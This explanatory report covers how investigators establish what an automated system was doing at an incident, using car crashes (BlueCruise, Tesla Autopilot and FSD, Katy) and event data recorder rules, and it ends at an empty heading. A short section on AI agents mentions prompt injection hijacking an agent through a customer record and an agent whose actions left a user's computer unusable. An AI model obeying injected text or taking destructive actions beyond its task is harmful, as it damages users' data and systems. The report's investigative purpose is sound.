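# Establishing what an automated system was doing at the moment of an incident

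## What has to be established, and who establishes it

Many cars now steer and control their own speed on highways, and AI programs edit files, send messages and make purchases for their users. After a crash or a destructive computer action, somebody has to find out what the automated system and the person were each doing at that moment. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, often does this work. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says the country's first fatal crash under partial automation happened on May 7, 2016, in Williston, Florida.

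Asking whether the automation was on is not enough, because it can be on during a crash without having steered the car into it. In a hypothetical case, a car is traveling along a highway with automated steering and cruise control on. The steering system commands a slight left turn to follow the lane, but at the same instant the driver pulls the wheel to the right, and the car goes right and hits the barrier.

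An investigator therefore has to answer three questions of fact:

- What state was the system in? The automation state is which functions the system was performing at a given instant, and whether each was available, engaged (switched on and performing its function), overridden, off or faulted.
- What commands did the system issue?
- Whose input took effect?

In the invented case, the system was engaged until the driver's pull overrode it, its command was "left", and the driver's input took effect. An override is a human input that takes precedence over the system's command, whether or not it switches the system off. In some driverless fleets, the input that took effect could also have come from remote assistance staff, who respond to queries from the vehicle and, in some of these fleets, can drive it remotely.

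### Levels of automation, and the records

The usual scale of driving automation comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, summarizes the scale in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 0, the car provides only warnings or momentary emergency intervention. At Level 1, it continuously helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, or partial automation, it helps with both, while the driver watches the road and remains fully responsible for driving. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. A system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system (ADS).

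A level describes what a feature can do and what the human's job is while it runs, but not whether the feature was running at the time of an incident. A car with a Level 2 feature is driven manually much of the time, and the switch between manual driving and the feature can happen in a second.

Investigators use records to establish what happened at a particular instant. A recorder stores data inside the vehicle. The event data recorder (EDR), usually part of the airbag module, keeps a few seconds of data around a crash. Telematics is data that the vehicle sends by radio to its manufacturer. A log is a chronological list of events that a program writes as it runs. People's memories are less reliable, even when they are partly right. After one of the crashes described below, the driver told police that the car had been in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph. The data confirmed that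 it had been in "auto drive", but the airbag module had recorded a speed of 72.4 mph.

### The three questions in two real crashes

That crash is one of two covered in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On February 24, 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph. On March 3, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E ran into a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota. Three people died in the two crashes. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in its hands-free mode.

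An investigator has to give the state of each function separately, and BlueCruise alone has several states. Less than two minutes before the Philadelphia impact, it went from standby to off, back to standby, then to a mode that requires hands on the wheel, and then to hands-free, all within 27 seconds. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function in these cars, and a driver can turn it off while BlueCruise keeps running. Sometimes a function leaves no trace. For example, nothing in the Mach-E records whether the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit was operating.

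The San Antonio airbag module recorded that automatic emergency braking was enabled and that the vehicle never requested it. The NTSB points out that these two entries together distinguish a driver who has switched automatic braking off from a system that has detected no hazard. A record showing only that there was no automatic braking would fit either case. A record of a command also does not show that the command was carried out. In Philadelphia, the car requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second before impact, but the module does not record whether a requested warning is carried out, so it is unknown whether the driver saw or heard one.

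As for whose input took effect, neither car's data showed any braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system. The San Antonio car's steering wheel moved slightly, which the NTSB attributed to the system holding its lane. That attribution is well supported, but it is an inference, because the wheel angle alone doesn't show whether the driver or the system turned the wheel. Similarly, one of Ford's telematics feeds records changes of driving mode but not whether the driver or the system made them.

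### Cause and blame

The three answers are nearly the same for both crashes. Hands-free mode was engaged, the system commanded no automatic braking, and the driver took no evasive action. The NTSB nevertheless found different causes. The first cause it listed for San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the automation and likely came from the navigation display. For Philadelphia, it first listed the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone. It also found that the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and Ford's inadequate integration of its speed-management system with BlueCruise were contributing factors.

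To establish the cause, the investigators needed evidence beyond the system's state, such as eye-tracking data, toxicology and phone records. They also needed to know how Ford had designed the system. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford said it made this choice because of the danger of braking for signs and overpasses. So a system can be engaged, behave as its maker intended, and still fail to slow for a stopped car. The NTSB listed the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda automatically as a contributing factor, but did not find that anything had malfunctioned.

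Assigning blame is a further step that depends on rules as well as facts. For example, a chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, tells users of Level 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". This rule makes the user responsible regardless of who or what moved the wheel. An investigator who writes "the driver was driving" should make clear whether this means that the person was responsible for driving or was physically operating the controls.

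### Who asks, and for what purpose

The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it determines the facts and one or more "probable causes" (unrelated to the probable cause police need for an arrest) and issues safety recommendations. It does not determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, with an exception for suspected crimes, and it alone decides when and how to test evidence and extract data. It can bring in a manufacturer as a "party" to give technical help, but the company may not send a lawyer or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. No outside agency takes part in deciding the probable cause.

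NHTSA wants to know whether the vehicle has a safety defect, which can lead to a recall. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system or an ADS was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. That window is useful to a regulator looking for patterns, but it is too wide to establish whether the system was on at impact, because a driver may have switched it off 20 seconds earlier. Companies must also file whether or not they have verified the information, so an entry in NHTSA's public data is a company's report, not an agency finding. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. The agency is keeping the order in its current form and plans to codify it through rulemaking.

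Police and prosecutors ask whether someone committed a crime. Police are usually first at the scene, and the evidence they collect may be all that is available later. San Antonio police interviewed the driver on body camera and retrieved the airbag module's data themselves. In Philadelphia, state police obtained a blood sample by warrant. Newsday reported that prosecutors had charged the Philadelphia driver with DUI homicide and that the case was pending, with no trial date. The same few seconds of driving were therefore before both a criminal court and a safety board, which does not assign blame.

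Civil courts decide who owes damages to whom. The NTSB notes that federal law bars any part of its report from being admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. The two sides therefore have to prove the automation state without the report, normally from the underlying data and through their own experts.

Manufacturers want to know what the system was doing so that they can meet reporting duties, evaluate and improve the product, and defend themselves. They often learn of a crash late. Ford learned of the one in San Antonio after about two weeks, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, from the NTSB. Yet manufacturers may be the only ones able to read the evidence. After the NTSB removed the driver-monitoring module from the San Antonio car, Ford worked with the module's supplier to retrieve and decrypt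 the data, using a tool that is not on the market. Ford therefore supplied part of the evidence that others used to judge its product.

### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, running in software that lets it take actions over many steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this software "scaffolding". A user types an instruction, and the scaffolding passes it to the model. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. The scaffolding executes the call and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call. This loop continues until the task ends or someone stops it.

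Suppose an office worker asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer database and lets it use the worker's own login. That afternoon 4,000 genuine entries disappear, and the database log lists the deletion under the worker's user name. The same questions arise as in the highway case. Was the agent running, waiting for approval, or stopped? Which tool calls did it issue? Did one of those calls delete the entries, or did something the worker typed in another window? If the worker approved the call that deleted the entries, the record should show that too, since approving a command is different from writing it.

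The cause again has to be established separately. The instruction may have been vague, the software around the model (its scaffolding) may have hidden an error message from it, or a customer record may have contained text written to hijack the agent (prompt injection). Ezell and colleagues treat these as hypotheses to test against the activity log, the record of everything that went into and came out of the model and its scaffolding. They mention a real case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left it unusable.

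A person and an automated agent can both use the same login, much as a person and a machine can both steer a car, and the results can look the same to the system that receives them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent's request on a user's behalf as "often logged indistinguishably" from the user's own action. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) extends this to "every downstream log". That broader claim holds where the person's credential is the only identity that reaches those logs. It may not hold where credentials carry separate identifiers for the person and the agent, as some described in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents never run under the credentials of the person they serve. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that security professionals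 have warned users against sharing credentials since passwords were introduced.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Most of the organizations surveyed therefore had at least one place where they could not trace an action to a person. The paper suggests that accountability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments, but the survey counted organizations. A company that can trace its agents everywhere except in one old system falls outside the 28 percent, so it is hard to say how common the problem is across deployments.

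The institutions are also newer. A company's security staff, the agent's developer, an insurer or a court may want an answer. But Ezell and colleagues found that the public databases of AI incidents drew on news reports and voluntary submissions, and lacked the activity logs an investigator would need. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents.

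### The order of work

Whether the system is a car or an agent, the investigator first decides which function is in question, at which instant, and what will count as "engaged". The investigator then finds out what each recorder keeps, because a missing entry suggests that something didn't happen only if the recorder would have logged it. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car held no data about the crash, perhaps because it lost power, so the missing data are not evidence that BlueCruise was idle. The data then have to be protected from repair shops, overwriting and routine deletion before anyone aligns the records to a common clock. The investigator can use the resulting timeline to try to separate human inputs from machine commands.

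An investigator of an incident involving agents has to reconstruct events from whatever logs exist today. This raises the design questions of what a log should contain and how its keeper can prove that it is complete and unaltered. When records are missing, or only one side holds them, the last task is to decide how much the available evidence can support.

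## Deciding what "engaged" means before reading the data

In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA counted 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept running. A single yes or no on whether the automation was engaged would be wrong about either the steering or the speed. An investigator can avoid this by writing down which functions the finding covers, and at which instant, before opening any data. If the definition comes afterward, others may suspect that someone chose it for the result it gives.

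### A separate state for each function

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, describes Autopilot as two features in use at the same time. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and a following distance, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Most Level 2 cars also have a function that checks whether the driver is paying attention, for example with a cabin camera or by sensing hands on the wheel. Each function can be off, available, engaged, overridden or faulted independently of the others. An available function issues no commands, but the driver can switch it on. An overridden function is still on, while a faulted one has detected a failure and cannot run.

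An override and a disengagement differ in what the system does after the person releases the control. If a driver presses the accelerator with ordinary cruise control on, the car speeds up, then returns to the set speed when the driver lifts off, so the driver has only overridden the system. If the driver brakes instead, the cruise control disengages and stays off until somebody switches it on again.

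Whether a driver's steering switches a system off or only suspends it can depend on who made the car. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA's fuller account of its Autopilot investigation, compares Tesla's system with those of other makers. Steering by hand against Autosteer switched it off. The other systems NHTSA tested suspended lane centering, then resumed it without further action by the driver. A tug on the wheel three seconds before a crash could therefore leave automated steering off in a Tesla but only suspended in another car.

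For every change of state, the investigator should note the time, the function, the old and new states, and who or what started the change. The entry should also name the control the driver used (brake, wheel, button or stalk) or give the reason the system made the change, such as a fault or lost lane markings. An entry for one of the accidental switch-offs might read: "steering, engaged to off, 4.0 seconds before impact, started by the driver through the wheel; speed, engaged, no change." If the data do not show who or what started a change, the investigator should record that detail as "unknown".

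The person's belief about the system's state belongs on a separate line from the actual state, because the two can differ. On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. During the approach, the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, had gone into a mode called HOLD and stopped maintaining airspeed, but the pilot flying believed it was still doing so. The NTSB included the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control in its findings on the cause. An investigator would need the mode data to avoid recording the speed function as engaged, and the pilot's account to explain why the pilot did not act.

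Drivers can make the same kind of mistake. NHTSA examined 55 of the accidental steering switch-offs in detail. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's force on the wheel overrode Autopilot. Because the cruise control was still holding the speed, a driver would have had little to notice before the car left its lane. One stated aim of Tesla's December 2023 recall remedy was to reduce "mode confusion", the engineering term for a person's mistaken belief about what an automated system is doing.

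### Three rules for choosing the instant

Even with a state for each function, whether the system counts as engaged depends on the instant the investigator picks. The investigator can pick that instant by one of three rules, each suited to a different purpose.

The impact rule uses the system's state at first contact. It is easy to apply because the recorder marks that moment or one close to it, and it suits a narrow question such as whether the system was still sending commands when the car hit.

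The last-chance rule uses the system's state at the last moment when somebody could still have avoided the collision. It fits questions about cause better than the impact rule, because nothing that happens after that moment can prevent the crash. But no recorder stores that moment, so the investigator has to calculate it from the speed, the road surface and an assumed reaction time.

The 30-second rule in NHTSA's crash-reporting order counts any engagement during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The window dates from the order's first version, issued in June 2021 (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). NHTSA revised its definition of "engaged" in 2023 (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The current definition, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing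 General Order 2021-01* (2025), also covers attempts to hand some or all of the driving to a driver assistance system or an automated driving system (ADS), "even if the attempt is rejected, aborted, or underway" in the 30 seconds before the crash begins or at any point until it ends.

That definition adds failed attempts but does not describe what a system must be doing to count as engaged in the ordinary case. It covers a car whose automation never drove because the system refused to engage when the driver pressed the button. This makes sense for a regulator, which would rather receive too many reports than miss a defect in how a system accepts or refuses control. In a finding about a single crash, it would mislead anyone who took "engaged" in its everyday sense.

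The rules can differ widely in how they treat the same crash. Suppose a car is traveling at 72 mph (105.6 feet per second) toward a stopped truck, and the system switches itself off 0.8 seconds before impact. The car is then about 84 feet from the truck (105.6 × 0.8). If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and move a foot to the brake, the car would cover about 158 feet in that time (105.6 × 1.5), so it reaches the truck before the driver has touched the pedal.

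The investigator then adds the braking distance to the reaction distance. If the tires and road allow steady braking at 22.5 feet per second squared (about 0.7 g, plausible on dry pavement), the car needs 105.6² ÷ (2 × 22.5), or about 248 feet, to stop. Reaction and braking together take about 406 feet, which the car covers in 3.8 seconds at its original speed. The driver's last chance to stop short of the truck was therefore 3.8 seconds before impact, three seconds before the system switched off.

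The driver's last chance to avoid the crash depends on the assumptions. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, it moves back to 4.8 seconds before impact, but it may come later if there was an empty lane to steer into. An automated system that reacted at once could have braked to a stop from 2.3 seconds before impact. The finding should state which of these assumptions the investigator used.

Here are the answers for this car and for some variations on it, with the driver's last chance at 3.8 seconds:

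| What happened before impact | Impact rule | Last-chance rule | 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| System switches itself off at 0.8 s | Off | Engaged | Engaged |
| Driver brakes at 0.8 s, which switches the system off | Off | Engaged | Engaged |
| Driver's pull on the wheel switches off only the steering at 3 s | Steering off, speed engaged | Both engaged | Engaged |
| Driver switches the system off at 20 s | Off | Off | Engaged |
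| System refuses the driver's attempt to switch it on at 10 s | Off | Off | Engaged |

The top two rows match under every rule, and only the record of who started the change shows that the system disengaged on its own in one crash and a person disengaged it in the other. The 30-second rule gives the same answer for every crash, so it cannot distinguish between them. The impact rule groups a car that drove itself to within 84 feet of the truck with one that a person had been driving for 20 seconds.

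The last-chance rule is the best of the three for a finding about cause, if the investigator shows the calculation. It is still sensible to report the state at impact and any engagement in the previous 30 seconds, since a court or regulator may need those answers.

NHTSA's crash analysis used a related measure. For 109 frontal crashes, the agency had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The time was ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. In more than half of the crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds, which is longer before impact than the last chance to act in the 72 mph example under either reaction time. Speeds and roads varied, so not all of those drivers could necessarily have stopped, but the times show why the system's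 state in the final second would have been a poor guide to what went wrong.

### The Katy crash

A recent crash in Texas shows how a system can be both "engaged" and "overridden". At about 8 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and into a brick house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police the car had been in Full Self-Driving mode and told paramedics it was on "Autopilot", according to court papers described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). He also said he had "passed out". Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a more capable Tesla feature than Autopilot but still a Level 2 system.

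Tesla publicly disputed this account within days. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) quotes a post by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of artificial intelligence, who wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" by pressing the accelerator all the way. He added that the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still down after the crash. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that the driver's account made no sense because FSD "drives slowly through neighborhood streets".

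The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on July 15, was the federal investigators' first account. It states that the driver "had engaged" FSD at the time of the crash. It also states that, according to data recovered from the car, the driver "manually overrode FSD (Supervised) by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%" before the crash. The car was going more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street. The NTSB labels all of this preliminary.

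The driver was right that FSD had been on, and Tesla was right that the driver had overridden it, but neither statement gives the state of each function. According to court records described in FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, FSD switched on the left turn signal and the steering wheel began to turn left as the car approached a side street. Then the accelerator went down, the wheel began turning right, and the car headed toward the house. The pedal reached 100 percent within six seconds.

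This sequence makes it clear enough that the accelerator input took precedence over the system's speed command, but not what was controlling the steering. *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026), a Marquette University Law School faculty blog post, recalls trial evidence about an older Tesla system in the Key Largo crash, which led to a large verdict against the company. In that crash, pressing the accelerator with Autopilot on overrode the cruise control but left Autosteer, automatic emergency braking and collision warnings running. The author is not certain that FSD works the same way, but thinks that calling the whole system "overridden" is probably somewhat misleading.

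Some news coverage went beyond the evidence. According to the *Fortune* headline on an Associated Press story by Condon (2026), *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, investigators found that a human was steering the car. The NTSB wrote that the driver pressed the accelerator, but did not mention steering. It has not said whether the driver turned the wheel to the right or the system did so after abandoning the left turn.

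The three rules give these answers for Katy:

- Impact: the speed function was overridden, if Tesla is right that the pedal stayed down through the crash. The state of the steering is unknown.
- Last chance: nobody can apply this rule from the published facts. The car was gaining speed, so the calculation needs a second-by-second speed record and the car's distance from the house.
- 30 seconds: FSD was engaged, and because someone died, the crash falls under NHTSA's reporting order despite the override.

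The reason for the accelerator press is also undetermined. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports, citing court documents, that medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, that the driver had no alcohol or street drugs in his system, and that investigators found no mechanical fault. The investigators also found phone searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The driver may have pressed the pedal out of impatience, but the searches do not show what happened that evening. He could also have held the pedal down after the crash because he had lost consciousness or mistaken it for the brake. The negative tests make some medical causes less likely but do not rule out every kind of faint.

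The preliminary text also does not give the state of the driver-monitoring function or of automatic emergency braking. If the driver did lose consciousness, it matters a lot whether the car detected this and what it did next. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause in July and does not appear to have published a later finding by early December 2026. In mid-July the driver had not entered a plea to the manslaughter charge, and the arraignment was due in August, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

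### Systems that switch off just before impact

Critics of Tesla have long suspected that its cars drop out of Autopilot just before a crash so that the company can blame the driver. The suspicion has some factual basis. When NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot investigation in June 2022, it reported that in 16 crashes into stopped emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car, on average, less than one second before the first impact.

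By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use at the time or shortly before. It sorted them as follows:

| NHTSA's category | Crashes | Of which fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a low-traction road | 145 | 0 |
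| Accidental steering override, cruise control still on | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: not enough data | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Crash involving the test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The agency based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the top three rows. It could not assess 131 of the other 489, about one in seven of all 956 crashes. Investigators used onboard video, event data recorders and logs for the 446 earlier crashes, but relied primarily on Tesla's narratives for the remaining 510, with video and logs for only some of them.

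None of these categories is specifically for cases in which the system switched itself off just before impact. The closing documents contain no count of such cases and no allegation that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off in order to shift blame, so that suspicion has to be tested with other evidence.

Switching a system off just before impact would not help its maker avoid reporting the crash to the regulator. The 30-second rule has covered late switch-offs since 2021. At 72 mph, a system would have to switch off three-fifths of a mile before impact to fall outside the window, which is far too early to be a reaction to an imminent collision. The rule applies only if the maker hears of the crash and has some evidence that the system was engaged, but switching off in the last second makes neither less likely.

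There are also ordinary reasons for a system to stop in the last second. Drivers often react then, and braking or steering can end automatic control. NHTSA could identify the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78 percent, the driver did not steer or steered that late. Because each figure combines drivers who reacted late with drivers who never reacted, neither shows how many switch-offs drivers caused. Emergency braking may also take over from Autopilot, and it had intervened in about half of the crashes in the June 2022 sample. A system may also disengage because the scene ahead exceeds what it can handle, which is a safety problem in itself because the handover comes too late for any driver to use.

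In the 111 crashes involving accidental overrides, Autosteer was no longer working when the car left its lane, so under the impact rule the steering system would not be considered involved. NHTSA still counted these crashes as part of the problem. It attributed them chiefly to inattentive drivers together with the design of Autopilot, which switched its steering off when a driver made a manual correction.

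The timing of a switch-off therefore cannot establish a motive. Better evidence would be a design document stating that purpose, or logs showing repeated switch-offs that driver input, a fault or emergency braking doesn't explain. The suspicion is stronger for public statements, because a company could say truthfully that its system "was not engaged at impact" about a car that had driven itself until 0.8 seconds earlier. The 30-second rule governs reports to NHTSA, not press releases or arguments to a jury. Anyone who receives such a statement should ask when each function switched off, and who or what switched it off.

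## What each recorder keeps and what it leaves out

Almost every new car has an event data recorder (EDR). Federal regulations list the fields an EDR must hold, but no US rule requires a car to record whether its automated steering or cruise control was on. An American investigator who wants the state of each function depends on what the manufacturer chose to store.

The UN vehicle rules that Europe applies require a car's crash recorder to keep some data about automation. For one kind of Level 3 system, they also require a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs handovers between driver and system whether or not the car crashes.

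| Recorder | What starts a recording | Time covered before a crash | Automation fields | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US EDR, current rule | Airbag firing or sudden change in speed | 5 s, 2 readings a second | None required | Anyone with the commercial tool and a legal right to the data |
| US EDR, phased in from September 2028 | Same | 20 s, 10 readings a second | None required | Same |
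| Ford's BlueCruise module | A crash | 2 s | Ford's choice | Ford, or others with its help |
| Ford's telematics | Runs during normal driving | No fixed period | Changes of driving mode | Ford |
| European EDR | Same as US, plus pedestrian-protection devices | 5 s, 2 readings a second | Status of cruise control, emergency braking and automatic steering | Depends on national law |
| DSSAD | Any event on a set list | No fixed period | Activation, deactivation, takeover requests and reasons | Depends on national law |

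### The US event data recorder

The US standard for event data recorders (EDRs) is Part 563 of the federal transportation regulations, which NHTSA issued in 2006. It sets requirements for any EDR a manufacturer installs, but doesn't require cars to have one. NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have an EDR.

According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the EDR holds recent readings in temporary memory and writes them to permanent memory when a crash occurs. A capacitor supplies the power in case the crash cuts off the battery. The EDR saves the readings when an airbag (or another restraint that cannot be reset) fires, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Hitting a pedestrian may cause neither, because a person is much lighter than a car, and the EDR may then keep nothing.

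Fifteen fields are mandatory, and most concern the force of the crash, the seat belts and the airbags. Only three describe the driving before the crash: speed, whether the brake was on, and the position of either the accelerator pedal or the engine throttle. Which of the two positions is recorded matters because cruise control can open the throttle while the driver's foot is off the pedal. Steering angle, engine speed, antilock braking and stability control are optional.

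Under the current rule, the EDR takes these readings twice a second for five seconds. A car at 72 mph covers about 53 feet between readings. A driver could tap the brake, or jerk the wheel and let go, in that time, and neither would appear in the data. At ten readings a second, that distance falls to about 11 feet.

The time given for each reading is also approximate. A reading labeled "one second before the crash" may have been taken at any point from 1.1 seconds before the crash to the crash itself. A car at 72 mph travels 116 feet in that time. The amended tables in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) include the faster recording rate but keep this tolerance. The new recorders will therefore show the sequence of a driver's actions in finer detail, but may not time them any more precisely relative to the impact.

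Manufacturers must make a tool for reading the EDR commercially available within 90 days of a vehicle's first sale. *NHTSA Crash Investigation Sampling System Event Data Recorder Data Element Benchmarking Study* (Wiacek, Firey and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of equipping 40 of NHTSA's investigation sites with these tools at about $1.8 million, or $45,000 each. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and anyone else can retrieve them only under one of the law's exceptions.

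### From 5 seconds to 20

In 2015, Congress told NHTSA to study how long an EDR must record to show why a crash happened, and then to set that period by rule. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that five-second recordings began too late to capture the start of the driver's steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which the car left the road.

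The researchers then used data from instrumented cars in everyday driving to measure how long drivers' actions lasted. To cover 90 percent of cases, a recorder would need 12.3 seconds of data for rear-end crashes, 6 seconds for road departures, and 16 to 18.6 seconds for intersections, depending on their width. In December 2024, NHTSA set the new requirement at 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. This applies to the three mandatory driving fields, and to the four optional ones if a manufacturer records them.

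The longer window would easily include the driver's last chance to stop in the earlier stopped-truck example, but it is still shorter than the 30-second window in NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

Manufacturers and suppliers objected to almost every part of the change. SAE International's EDR committee argued that five seconds was enough and that the study relied on older cars without modern safety features. GM said eight seconds was more than enough. NHTSA replied that the second half of the study had used newer cars, in which antilock brakes came on between two and nine seconds before a crash.

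GM calculated that the memory needed for each recorded event would grow from about 720 bytes to 8,260, while NHTSA estimated an increase of only 1,330 bytes. Much of the difference arises because GM counted 46 fields, all of which it preferred to record at the same rate, while the rule covers seven. NHTSA answered that manufacturers could record the other fields at a lower rate or free up memory by keeping only the mandatory ones.

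That second suggestion could make automation harder to investigate, because every automation field is voluntary. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, had warned that a short deadline might lead some companies to stop recording driver-assistance status. An investigator could then have four times as many seconds of speed and braking data but no record of whether the automation was on.

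SAE's committee also said that recording 20 seconds of driving before a test crash would take a track more than 985 feet long, and that no such facility existed. NHTSA pointed out that the car could idle for most of that time before accelerating.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) reports that the trade group estimated the first-year cost at $231.36 million, made up of $8.4 million in development and testing for each of 17 manufacturers and $5.40 per vehicle. NHTSA's estimate was $13.26 million to $33.52 million a year. The agency acknowledged that it could not estimate the savings from avoiding redesigns in the middle of a model's production run, so its figure leaves out part of what the manufacturers were objecting to. That omission does not explain the whole gap, because even without the $143 million for development and testing, the industry's estimate is about $88.6 million a year,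 more than two and a half times NHTSA's upper figure.

Manufacturers had more success on lead time. Suppliers said they finish software 18 months before production starts and need another 18 months to deliver a validated update, then 18 more for testing and certification. NHTSA had first proposed a one-year lead time, then set a deadline of September 2027. In the 2024 rule, it said it did not share the concern that companies would switch off their EDRs to avoid missing the deadline, but by May 2026 it was citing that risk as a reason for delay.

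The NHTSA rule published that month phases in the new requirement by date of manufacture:

| Vehicles built from | Share of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2028 | 25 percent |
| September 1, 2029 | 50 percent |
| September 1, 2030 | 75 percent |
| September 1, 2031 | 100 percent |

Small-volume manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the upgrade needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. NHTSA replied that a disabled recorder would give researchers no data. Companies could threaten to disable their recorders because EDRs are voluntary. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making them mandatory, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly all new cars already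 had one.

Until the phase-in ends, two new cars from the same manufacturer may have recorders that cover different lengths of time. An investigator should check which recorder the car has before drawing conclusions from the absence of an action in the data.

### What manufacturers record by choice

Many manufacturers store more than Part 563 requires. Wiacek and colleagues compared 22 EDR reports from cars of model years 2022 to 2024, covering 15 manufacturers. The number of fields beyond those required ranged from 9 to 405. Eight manufacturers reported the status of adaptive cruise control, and seven reported the status of automatic emergency braking. Two had a field showing that a pedal had overridden the cruise control.

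None of the 15 reported the automatic-steering fields in the European rules. None reported a field in SAE's recommended practice that records whether the driver or the vehicle requested braking, although that field would help determine whose input took effect. The study covered only a few models per manufacturer and only data that standard tools can read, so some of the missing fields may exist elsewhere in the car.

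One such place is a separate driver-assistance module, whose manufacturer decides what triggers it, what it stores and for how long. Ford's BlueCruise module, which held nothing about one of the two 2024 crashes described earlier, keeps two seconds of data before impact. In the 72 mph example, that recording would start after the driver's last chance to stop. It could show that the system was on at the end, but not what it was doing before that chance passed.

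Telematics can cover a longer period, but no federal rule requires cars to transmit any data. Ford's system does not report airbag deployment, so the company cannot reliably recognize a crash from the data it receives. In San Antonio, the transmitted data ended five and a half minutes before the impact.

These differences affect the public crash statistics. The NTSB found that Tesla filed 2,439, or about 85 percent, of the Level 2 crash reports in NHTSA's database from July 2021 through December 2025. No other manufacturer filed more than 99. Telematics was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports, while Ford learned of at most two crashes that way. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, so its totals cannot be used to rank manufacturers by safety.

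### The European event data recorder

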